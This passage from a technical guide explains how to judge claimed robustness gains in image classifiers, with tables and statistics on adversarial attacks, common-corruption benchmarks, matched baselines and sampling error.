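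Each norm therefore needs its own gradient-free check. The noise-and-filter defence DIGN lost almost no accuracy to an ℓ2 attack, but this is weak evidence of a broad gain if that attack relied on the same unreliable gradients as the ℓ∞ attacks.

An attacker can also mix perturbation types, using part of each limit. For a linear model, mixing two norms gives no advantage. If a full ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by A and a full ℓ1 attack lowers it by B, a mixture with shares β and 1 − β lowers it by βA + (1 − β)B, which can't exceed the larger of A and B. On the best CIFAR-10 network, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 lowered worst-case accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ with rotations lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%, so testing ℓ∞ and rotations separately misses many errors.

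### A score for unforeseen attacks

Accuracies under different attack types are hard to compare because the limits have different units. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, compare each accuracy with what training on that very attack can achieve. For an attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆, a model M has an unforeseen-attack score of

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ).

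Acc is the model's accuracy under attack A. ATA is the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues obtained by adversarial training against A, with a fixed architecture. A score of 100 means the model does as well overall as networks trained on the attack. Besides ℓ∞ and ℓ2, they give CIFAR-10 values for ℓ1, JPEG and elastic attacks. The JPEG attack perturbs the frequency coefficients of a compressed image, and the elastic attack warps the image. Each cell gives the ATA in per cent and the corresponding attack size. The ℓ1 sizes are for pixel values from 0 to 255.

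| Size | ℓ1 | JPEG | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε₁ | 92.2 at 195 | 89.7 at 0.03125 | 87.4 at 0.125 |
| ε₂ | 90.0 at 390 | 87.0 at 0.0625 | 81.3 at 0.25 |
| ε₃ | 83.2 at 780 | 83.1 at 0.125 | 72.1 at 0.5 |
| ε₄ | 73.8 at 1,560 | 78.6 at 0.25 | 58.2 at 1 |
| ε₅ | 47.4 at 6,240 | 69.7 at 0.5 | 45.4 at 2 |
| ε₆ | 35.3 at 24,960 | 35.4 at 1 | 27.8 at 8 |
| Sum of ATA | 421.9 | 443.5 | 372.2 |

Suppose a model's accuracies under the elastic attack are 80%, 70%, 55%, 35%, 10% and 0%. They sum to 250, so the score is 100 × 250/372.2, or about 67. The evaluator runs six attacks and doesn't have to train any models. Testing several sizes matters because a model can look robust to small distortions but fail on large ones, as one of Kang's ℓ2-trained networks did under the elastic attack.

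mUAR is the mean UAR over attacks not used in training. Kang and colleagues use six such attacks on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, and adversarial versions of fog, snow and Gabor noise, a striped texture. The next table shows the results as they raised the ℓ∞ limit in training.

| ℓ∞ training limit | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR for ℓ∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
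| 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Between 4/255 and 16/255, the ℓ∞ score rises by 17 points while the mean score for unseen attacks falls by almost 5. Someone who tested only ℓ∞ would therefore choose the network that is worse for general use. Training with ℓ2 perturbations gave a better mUAR, 50.7, and training on both norms with twice the computation raised it only to 50.9.

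Some of the gain on unseen attacks is possible without adversarial training. AugMix, which blends several randomly transformed copies of each training image, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering clean accuracy. But that network scored only 6.1 against ℓ∞ attacks, so a higher mUAR doesn't imply robustness to standard adversarial attacks.

Kang's evaluation attacks take 200 steps towards one randomly chosen wrong class, so dividing a new model's accuracy under a stronger untargeted attack by the published ATA values would make the model look less robust than it is. The CIFAR-10 ATA values come from a ResNet-56 in 2019, so a larger modern network could have a UAR above 100. A mean over the three CIFAR-10 attack types is not comparable with mUAR, which averages over six.

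*Position* (2024) describes research on unforeseen attacks as limited and calls for defences that can adapt to new attacks. It reports that stronger regularisation improves robustness to unseen attacks but lowers clean accuracy, and that nobody can reliably predict which other attack types a given defence will resist. The evaluator therefore has to measure robustness to each type of interest.

### Small training limits and corruption accuracy

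Common corruptions are another kind of unseen perturbation, and the largest training limit is not the best here too. Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ℓ∞ perturbations. Its corruption accuracy was 82.7% with a limit of 1/255 but 73.8% with 8/255, slightly below the 74.6% of standard training. They used FGSM at small limits and ten-step PGD at 8/255 to avoid catastrophic overfitting, so such overfitting is unlikely to explain the drop.

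Their explanation is that a larger limit makes the network less sensitive to changes but also lowers its clean accuracy, and beyond some point the loss outweighs the benefit. Their results for ℓ2 training show that this point differs greatly between corruptions. The figures are accuracies in per cent without an attack.

| ℓ2 training limit | Average of 15 | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | Frost | Fog | Contrast |
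|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 47.1 | 51.5 | 80.6 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| 0.05 | 81.9 | 76.0 | 66.4 | 87.5 | 80.8 | 65.9 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 75.1 | 86.9 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 73.7 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 44.0 |

The best ℓ2 limit on average is 0.1, a fifth of the usual limit in security work. The best limit is smaller for frost and larger for impulse noise. Accuracy on fog and contrast already drops at 0.01, the smallest limit tested, and keeps falling with each increase.

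It is surprising that training with such small limits helps at all, because most corruptions lie far outside a limit of 0.1. The average ℓ2 distance between a clean image and its corrupted version ranges from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightness change. Distance is also a poor guide to difficulty, since for elastic distortion it falls from 7.37 to 4.76 as severity rises. A network can therefore gain accuracy on large random changes and still be easy to attack just beyond its training limit.

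The gain also depends on the dataset. On a wider CIFAR-10 network, ℓ∞ training raised corruption accuracy from 75.6% to 84.8%, a gain similar to that on the ResNet-18. On ImageNet-100, accuracy rose only from 47.5% to 47.7%, even though Kireev and colleagues had searched for the best perturbation limit. A gain of eight points on CIFAR-10-C is therefore weak evidence of a similar gain on larger photographs.

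### Training at one noise strength

Kireev's network trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.05 on every image overfitted to that strength because nearly all the noise vectors had about the same length. The length of a noise vector with d independent values is close to σ√d, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.77. It rarely differs from this by more than 0.1, so nearly all the training images lie on a thin shell around the clean photographs. Training keeps the average loss low on the shell but not necessarily inside it, where clean and mildly noisy images are.

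When half of each batch stays clean, the network also trains at the centre of the shell. Corruption accuracy was 4.5 points higher with this scheme, and clean accuracy was 93.2% instead of 92.5%. However, Kireev and colleagues tuned each scheme separately, and the half-clean one did best at σ = 0.1, a different strength from the other network's. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the clean images.

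The contrast was larger on ImageNet-100. Training with noise on every image gave 46.7% corruption accuracy, below the 47.5% of standard training, while training with noise on half the images gave 55.2%. Leaving half the images clean only partly fixed the problem, because the network's loss still had a bump at σ = 0.2, where it was about 1.6 times the loss at σ = 0.45. Another option is to draw a new σ for each image from a range that starts at zero.

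Overfitting to one noise strength resembles what happens in FGSM training, where the loss is low after a full step but high after a partial one. Kireev and colleagues leave open whether the two have a common cause. Testing at a range of strengths exposes both. For noise, the evaluator measures accuracy at about ten values of σ, from zero to twice the training strength. If accuracy rises anywhere as the noise gets stronger, the model has overfitted to a particular strength. Adversarial training did not cause this overfitting in Kireev and colleagues' experiments.

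### Gains on noise, losses on fog and contrast

Three of the fifteen corruptions in the average are noise, so a method that helps mainly with noise can look generally useful. Averaging Kireev's per-corruption results separately for the three noises and the other twelve corruptions gives a different impression.

| Training | All 15 | Noise (3) | Others (12) | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
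| Standard | 74.6 | 52.9 | 80.1 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| Noise on every image | 80.5 | 84.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 58.4 |
| Noise on half of each batch | 85.0 | 89.8 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 66.3 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 limit 0.1 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.8 | 77.5 | 63.5 |

Training with noise on every image appears to add 5.9 points overall, but it lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on the twelve corruptions other than noise. The half-clean scheme beats adversarial training by 1.6 points overall, and that lead comes entirely from the noise corruptions. All three methods do worse than standard training on fog and contrast, by 10 to 18 points.

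The choice of average can even reverse a conclusion. In Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 81.0%. Yin and colleagues also report the mean corruption error,

mCE = (1/K) Σₖ [ Σₛ Eₖₛ(f) / Σₛ Eₖₛ(f₀) ],

where Eₖₛ is the error rate on corruption k at severity s, f is the model and f₀ the baseline. By this measure, the adversarially trained network was 8% worse than the baseline. It cut the error on impulse noise to 0.68 times the baseline's, but multiplied the error on fog by 2.7 and on brightness by 2.6, where the baseline had made few mistakes. Neither average is wrong, but they weigh the losses differently, so a reader needs the separate results. Their fifteen corruptions also include speckle noise and Gaussian blur instead of Gaussian noise and frost,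 which makes their averages not directly comparable with Kireev's.

### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the frequencies that each corruption changes. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture, as from a bright sky to dark ground, and high-frequency waves vary from one pixel to the next. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise contains all frequencies equally.

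Reducing contrast, for example, moves every value towards the image's mean x̄:

c(x) = x̄ + k(x − x̄), with 0 < k < 1.

The change is c(x) − x = −(1 − k)(x − x̄), a faint negative of the photograph, so it has the same mix of frequencies as the photograph, mostly low ones. Fog is also mostly low-frequency because it varies slowly across the picture.

The proposed explanation is that a network trained on noise or on attacked images learns to ignore high frequencies and to rely more on low ones. It then copes better with noise and worse with fog. Yin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

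- They added waves of a fixed size at one frequency at a time. Noise training and adversarial training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest.
- They added noise filtered to contain only the lowest frequencies. A normally trained network then made fewer than half as many errors as the other two.
- They trained a network behind a filter that removes high frequencies, without noise or attacks. Accuracy on pixelation rose from 73.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy on fog fell from 90.0% to 81.9% and on contrast from 82.3% to 69.2%.

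The filter experiment is the best evidence, because it changes the frequencies directly and produces the same trade-off.

However, training on low-frequency changes does not always help with low-frequency corruptions, as it should if those corruptions are hard because the network has not learned to tolerate such changes. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information that identifies the subject.

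Accuracy on low-contrast images may also fall for a simpler reason. A network trained at 8/255 learns to ignore changes of about 0.03. If a corruption cuts contrast to 15% of its original level, an outline that differed from its background by 0.2 now differs by only 0.03, so the network may ignore it. This is conjecture, but it would fit the steady fall in contrast accuracy as the training limit grows.

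The evaluator should measure frequency sensitivity for the model being tested. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) computes it from the Fourier transform of the input gradient and finds that it depends on the dataset, training method and architecture. Low sensitivity to high frequencies also does not protect a model from an attacker. When Yin and colleagues ran PGD on an adversarially trained network, the successful perturbations were concentrated in low frequencies. The LIME-refined network's 2% accuracy on foggy images under PGD could have a related cause, but its published results are not enough to tell.

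### What errors in noise imply about attacks

Noise and attacks are different tests, but a theorem connects them. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* starts with a linear classifier, for which the connection is exact. Let D be the ℓ2 distance from an image to the decision boundary. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for D gives

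D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance D to the nearest error is about 0.23. The noise vectors have a length of about 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is. If the classifier weighs all 3,072 values equally, reaching that error means changing each value by 0.23/55.4 = 0.004, or about one step out of 255. A network that rarely makes mistakes in strong noise can therefore still misclassify an image that is almost identical to the original.

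Real networks are not linear, but most test images fell close to the line this formula predicts. Adversarially trained networks deviated most, and their errors were somewhat further away than predicted.

Suppose a classifier misclassifies a share μ, below one half, of the copies of a photograph made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For any classifier, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Linear boundaries reach this bound, so no other shape of boundary can give a larger median distance at the same error rate.

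An evaluator can use this theorem to catch a weak attack. If a model misclassifies 10% of the noisy copies of a photograph at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.13 of an error. An ℓ2 attack with a limit of 0.5 that succeeds on only 20% of those copies must be missing errors. The calculation needs a separate error rate for each photograph, because an overall rate of 10% could mean that the model always fails on a tenth of the photographs and never on the rest. CIFAR-10-C stores only one noisy copy per severity, so measuring these rates requires many fresh noise draws for each photograph. The theorem also does not account for the limits on pixel values, so a small violation does not prove that the attack is weak.

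A simpler check is whether a defence improves accuracy in noise at all. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* applied this check to several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Each noisy image takes one forward pass to test, so the developers could have found this warning sign with little computation.

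Failing the noise check doesn't prove that a gain is false, since an adversarially trained digit classifier resisted small ℓ∞ perturbations but did no better in noise. Passing it proves little if the network was trained on noise. The theory also covers only Gaussian noise. Adversarial training improved accuracy in Gaussian noise but cut accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from about 85% to 55%.

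### Overlap between training and test corruptions

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of images, as a dominant way to improve corruption accuracy, but some of the transformations may resemble the test corruptions. Researchers usually remove exact matches, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, show that this is not enough. They overlaid copies of each image that were shifted or otherwise distorted in shape, and trained networks on the results. Overlaid shifted copies look blurred, so the networks did much better on motion blur without having trained on any blur. Changing colours in training gave no such gain.

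To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe each transformation t by its average effect on the last hidden layer of a normally trained network:

f(t) = mean over images of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ],

where h(x) is the layer's output for image x. The distance from a training scheme to a corruption is the distance between the corruption's average f and the closest of 100,000 transformations sampled from the scheme. They use the closest sample because a network can learn from rare examples. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share was almost zero.

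They then trained networks with 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine basic transformations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 on 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception, so resemblance doesn't explain everything. Some overlaps are also hard to guess. For example, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, resembles glass blur because that blur shuffles nearby pixels.

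If a gain comes from training augmentations that resemble the test corruptions, it should shrink on corruptions of a different kind. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions, chose the ten least like the originals, and set their strengths so that a normally trained network made about as many errors on them as on the originals. The CIFAR-10 version is called CIFAR-10-C̄ (read "C-bar"). AutoAugment applies a mixture of transformations that an automatic search selected for accuracy on clean images. The table gives error rates in per cent.

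| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C̄ | Gain on CIFAR-10-C | Gain on CIFAR-10-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.0 | 27.1 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 11.1 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

On the ten new corruptions, AutoAugment keeps about 80% of its CIFAR-10-C gain, AugMix 70% and Patch Gaussian a third. Patch Gaussian has lower error than AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C but higher error on the new corruptions. The third that it keeps comes from one kind of noise, on which its error is 9.0%, compared with 42.9% for standard training. On the other nine corruptions, it averages 25.5%, compared with 25.4% for standard training. AugMix averages 16.7% on those nine, so most of its gain doesn't depend on that one kind of noise.

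Five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error on the ImageNet version of the new set, and three made slightly fewer errors than on the original corruptions, so the new set is not simply harder.

Yin and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they trained on all the other corruptions and tested on the one they left out. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54.3% to 90.2%, because the training set still contained shot and speckle noise. Accuracy on fog barely changed, from 90.0% to 90.6%. Leaving out one corruption is therefore a weak test when similar ones remain in the training set. Mintun and colleagues regard the four official validation corruptions as too similar to the test set to show whether a gain generalises.

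### Testing corruptions step by step

1. List every transformation in the training recipe, including noise and the training attack, and mark each test corruption that looks like one of them.
2. Report accuracy on all fifteen corruptions for the method and its baseline, with and without the attack. Name every corruption on which the method does worse.
3. Recalculate the averages without the marked corruptions. If training used any noise, leave out all the noises, because training on one kind helps with the others.
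4. Test both models on a fresh set such as CIFAR-10-C̄, and compare the gain there with the gain on CIFAR-10-C.
5. Attack a sample of the fresh images with the original norm and limit, then with a second norm. Give the average and the worst case over the two norms.

Testing on the fresh set requires only forward passes until the last step. Ten corruptions at five severities make 500,000 images, which each model can process in less than a minute at the 10,000 passes a second assumed earlier.

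File formats can distort the comparison. On ImageNet images with the strongest Gaussian noise, one network was 57% accurate when the noise was added in memory, but only 10% accurate on the published JPEG files. Both models should be tested on the same stored images or with the same corruption code.

A corruption set tests robustness to unseen corruptions only if nobody has tuned the method on it. CIFAR-10-C̄ has been public since 2021, so the developers of a recent method may have used it for tuning. An evaluator can follow Mintun's recipe to make a new set by writing several dozen new corruptions, matching their strength to CIFAR-10-C with a normally trained network, and choosing the final ones before testing the method.

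If a model may have trained on CIFAR-10-C itself, as the LIME-refined network may have, the evaluator needs photographs from outside the CIFAR-10 test set as well as new corruptions. A model that trained on the test photographs could recognise them under any corruption.

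## Deciding whether the method caused the gain

A gain can persist under better attacks, other norms and new corruptions even if the proposed method did little to cause it. The new network may have trained for longer or with better settings, or its developers may have compared a lucky run with an ordinary one. The evaluator therefore needs a baseline that differs only in the method, and enough images and training runs to rule out chance.

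### Matching the baseline

The baseline should have the same architecture, training data, number of epochs and adversarial training as the new network. It also needs the same minor settings, which papers often leave to an appendix. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300 and the batch size from 32 to 256. The methods used three different values of weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every step. They then trained a wide residual network with PGD at 8/255 and changed only the weight decay.

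| Weight decay | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Changing this one number adds 5.8 points under AutoAttack, more than the gain reported for many new methods. Clean accuracy hardly changes, so it can't be used to detect a baseline with the wrong setting. Some choices matter much less, such as gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training, which changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.4 points on a ResNet-18. Replacing the usual optimiser with Adam on the same network lowered it by 4.5 points.

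Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, tried to remove such differences by reimplementing more than twenty training methods with one architecture, schedule and dataset, but the comparison still depends on the choice of baseline. Ordinary PGD training reached 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, and 50.49% with weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the network's weights. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, but the lower figure apparently comes from a network without it. Their conclusion that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training holds on CIFAR-10 when the lower figure is the baseline. The best single-step method, NuAT, is 0.4 points behind PGD training with weight averaging, though it trains in well under half the time.

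A baseline that shares the new method's adversarial training has to run the same training procedure, because a baseline trained on a stored set of attacked images would make almost any new method look good. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) shows how weak such a baseline can be, using small models on data other than images. One model trained on clean data plus ten PGD copies computed in advance against a normally trained model. When PGD attacked the finished model at ε = 0.1, its balanced accuracy was 34%, compared with 77% for a model trained on fresh attacks against its own current weights.

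If the new method includes FGSM training, the most useful control is plain FGSM training without the new component. The evaluator should tune the control's ε, for example over 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, with and without a random start, because an untuned control may collapse or nearly collapse. In Pan and Yao's experiments at 8/255, plain FGSM training reached 37.28% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM, which adds stronger starting noise, reached 47.77%. A new component could therefore appear to add ten points even if it only has the same effect as that noise. Small values of ε also matter for accuracy on unattacked corrupted images, which rose by eight points for Kireev's network with training at 1/255 alone. The best ε for corruptions will probably differ from the best ε for attacks, so it helps to report the whole sweep.

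### Removing one component at a time

The LIME method combines zeroed features, a sensitivity penalty and FGSM images. To find out which of these matter, the evaluator trains one network with the full method and three more that each lack one component. Every network has to train from scratch, because switching off a component in a finished network doesn't show how the network would have performed if trained without it. A further control would zero the same number of randomly chosen features. If it does as well as the full method, LIME's choice of features did not contribute to the gain.

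Removing components one at a time can mislead when two of them have the same effect. Suppose the full method scores 60%, removing either the zeroing or the penalty gives 59%, and removing both gives 50%. Each component appears to add only one point, but together they add ten. The evaluator therefore also needs a network with neither, which in this case is the plain FGSM control. Three components give only eight combinations, so training all eight is often feasible.

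Pang and colleagues' results show a small overlap of this kind. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain, added 0.55 points under AutoAttack, and a smoother activation function added 0.51. Together they added 0.82, less than the sum, although differences this small could be partly due to chance.

The choice of attack also affects these comparisons. Pang and colleagues tested a trick that stops the training attack early on some images. It raised clean accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD by only 0.9 points, but it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.9 points.

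### Keeping the test set out of the tuning

Developers choose a checkpoint, a learning rate and often several constants specific to their method. If they choose these using the score on CIFAR-10-C, or accuracy under the attack they later report, the final score is too high.

Choosing a single checkpoint on the test set may do little harm. Rice and colleagues obtained a robust error of 46.7% that way, and 46.9% when they chose the checkpoint on held-out training images. Picking the best of many settings on the test set is riskier. If 20 settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the best will score about 0.3 points above the average. With a standard deviation of 1 point, it will score about 1.9 points above the average.

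The usual remedy is to set aside some training images before training starts. Pan and Yao hold back 1,000 and choose each checkpoint by its accuracy on them under ten-step PGD. For a method aimed at CIFAR-10-C, the evaluator can corrupt the held-out images in ways that resemble none of the fifteen test corruptions. It is also safer to choose the checkpoint using one attack and report accuracy under another.

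The baseline should be tuned at least as much as the new method. Teymourian and colleagues sensibly kept SORA's settings fixed across datasets and architectures while allowing adjustments to the baselines. On several datasets, they report SORA's first run without any changes. They tried some settings on PathMNIST for both SORA and the baselines, so the results on the other new datasets are a cleaner test.

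### Using OODRobustBench as a yardstick

A matched baseline shows whether a method helped, but not whether the gain on corrupted images is larger than one would expect from the gain on ordinary images. *OODRobustBench* (Li et al.) helps answer the second question because it ran about 60,700 adversarial evaluations on 706 models, including 396 CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. It attacked each model on the ordinary test set and on 79 shifted sets, 75 of them from CIFAR-10-C. AutoAttack would have taken too long, so it used MM5, a faster attack whose results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

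For CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞, attacked accuracy is on average 18 percentage points lower on shifted images than on ordinary ones, and the two accuracies lie close to a straight line. Li and colleagues measure how far a model is from that line:

distance = R_shifted − β(R_ordinary),

where R is attacked accuracy and β(R_ordinary) is the line's prediction. The published scores and distances imply that the line is roughly

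β(x) = 0.713x − 5.2.

A method that adds 10 points on ordinary images should therefore add about 7 on shifted ones. Suppose a baseline scores 48% on ordinary images and 29% on shifted ones, and a new method scores 52% and 33.5%. Given the 4-point gain on ordinary images, the line predicts a gain of 2.9 points on shifted ones. The new method gains 4.5, so the remaining 1.6 points are extra resistance to the shift.

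Some real distances give a sense of scale. The accuracies are in per cent and the distances in points.

| Training | Ordinary, attacked | Shifted, attacked | Line's prediction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ResNet-18 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 30.0 | +0.2 |
| Variation regularisation, ResNet-18 | 48.9 | 31.4 | 29.7 | +1.7 |
| Attacks that change colours, ResNet-50 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 |
| Helper-based training (HAT), wide network | 60.9 | 35.1 | 38.2 | −3.1 |

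Variation regularisation, which penalises differences between the network's responses to different perturbations, gives one of the best results for a network with useful robustness, so an extra 1.6 points would be notable. The colour-trained network has the largest distance in the table but almost no robustness, so the distance is only meaningful alongside the accuracy.

A very large distance from the line probably means that something is wrong with the measurement. The LIME-refined network has 39.15% accuracy under PGD on clean images at ε = 0.03. The line therefore predicts about 23% on shifted images, but the reported figure on corrupted images is 60.44%. The comparison is rough, because the attacks differ and half of the weight in *OODRobustBench* goes to four sets of uncorrupted photographs, but these differences are unlikely to explain a distance of 38 points when the best methods are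 only about two points above the line.

To measure the distance precisely, an evaluator should run the same attack at 8/255 on the same sets. To use CIFAR-10-C alone, or a limit of 0.01, the evaluator should refit the line to models tested that way.

### Corruptions that depart from the line

The average over shifts can hide a serious failure. HAT, the network that lost 46 points of attacked accuracy under Gaussian noise, also lost 43 under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise, where the average losses were 12 and 8. The three noises make up a fifth of the corruptions, and the corruptions make up half of the score, so these losses put HAT only three points below the line. A report should therefore give the drop for each corruption. The average drop is 32 points under contrast and 30 under fog.

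The line also fits noise, fog and contrast less well than most other shifts. The fit on these shifts gets worse when Li and colleagues leave out the weaker models, so the line is least reliable there for the strong new models an evaluator is most likely to test. A high R² across models that range from poor to excellent does not guarantee an accurate prediction for any one of them. To judge a claimed gain of two points, how far similar models typically fall from the line is more informative than R².

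HAT's failure also shows that judging a method by one network is risky. Only one of the four HAT networks on RobustBench had the problem, so the training method alone can't be responsible. Li and colleagues saw similar drops in every network they tested that was trained with AutoAugment or another augmentation scheme, IDBH, but they did not identify the cause.

Later work bears on the trend only indirectly. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identifies counterexamples, at small perturbation limits, to the earlier finding that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on shifted data. It covers accuracy without an attack, when misleading features in the training data no longer hold, so it neither confirms nor refutes a linear trend between two accuracies under attack. The idea of such trends comes from research on accuracy without attacks, and *Accuracy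 on the Line* (2021) already reported that some shifts do not follow one. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) shows that a model's lead can vanish when the shift becomes slightly stronger, which is a good reason to report the five severities separately.

### Sampling error

If a model classifies a share p of n independent images correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n ).

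At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 1.5 points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so for a score of 60% on 1,000 images it runs from about 57% to 63%.

Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than these figures suggest, because many images are easy for both or hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question in tests of language models, and the same statistics apply to images. Suppose an attack on 1,000 images gives these counts:

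| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 560 | 70 |
| New model wrong | 40 | 330 |

The new model scores 63% and the old one 60%. Only the 110 images on which they disagree affect the difference. With b = 70 and c = 40, the gain and its standard error are

(b − c)/n = 3.0 points,

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n = √109.1 / 1,000 = 1.04 points.

The 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 5.0 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval that includes zero. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 70 to 40 would occur about 0.6% of the time.

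That calculation is for one test chosen in advance. If the method does nothing, an evaluator who tests each of the fifteen corruptions at the 5% level will get 0.75 false positives on average.

### Many versions of the same photograph

The 750,000 images of CIFAR-10-C come from only 10,000 photographs. A dog that is hard to recognise in fog will often be hard to recognise in snow, so the images are not independent. At 60% accuracy, the formula for independent images gives a standard error of 0.06 points, which is far too small.

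The remedy is to treat each photograph as one observation. For each photograph, the evaluator calculates the share of its 75 versions that the new model gets right, minus the share that the old model gets right. The standard error of the gain is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of photographs.

The correction can be large. If the results for two versions of a photograph have an average correlation of ρ, the simple standard error has to grow by a factor of

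√( 1 + (75 − 1)ρ ).

With ρ = 0.4, the factor is 5.5, which increases 0.06 points to 0.31. In Miller's example of a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for related questions tripled the standard error.

Correlation also affects which images to attack when computation is limited. Testing 1,000 photographs under all 75 conditions takes 75,000 images and, at the same correlation, gives an average with a standard error of about 1.0 point. Spreading the 75,000 images over all 10,000 photographs, with seven or eight conditions each, would reduce the standard error to about 0.34. Spreading the images out is therefore better for estimating an overall gain, though using the same photographs for every condition is still better for comparing fog with frost.

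### Variation between training runs

The calculations so far compare two particular networks. A claim about a training method must also account for the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images.

For ordinary training, this variation is small. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test set beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half, so the advantage of the best of several seeds is mostly luck.

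Scores from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually vary a little more. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives a standard deviation of 0.28 points over five seeds for PGD training evaluated with AutoAttack. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) gives 0.18 under 100-step PGD, and *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) gives about 0.5 for most of its scores.

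Single-step training can be far less stable. Pan and Yao report that ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce these figures. The mean would then be far from the result of any single run, so papers should list each run's result when results vary this much.

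Accuracy also varies more between retrained networks when the test images differ in kind from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet networks and estimated how much their true accuracy varied, after removing the noise due to a finite test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that accuracy on some ImageNet corruptions varied about ten times as much between retrained networks as accuracy on uncorrupted images.

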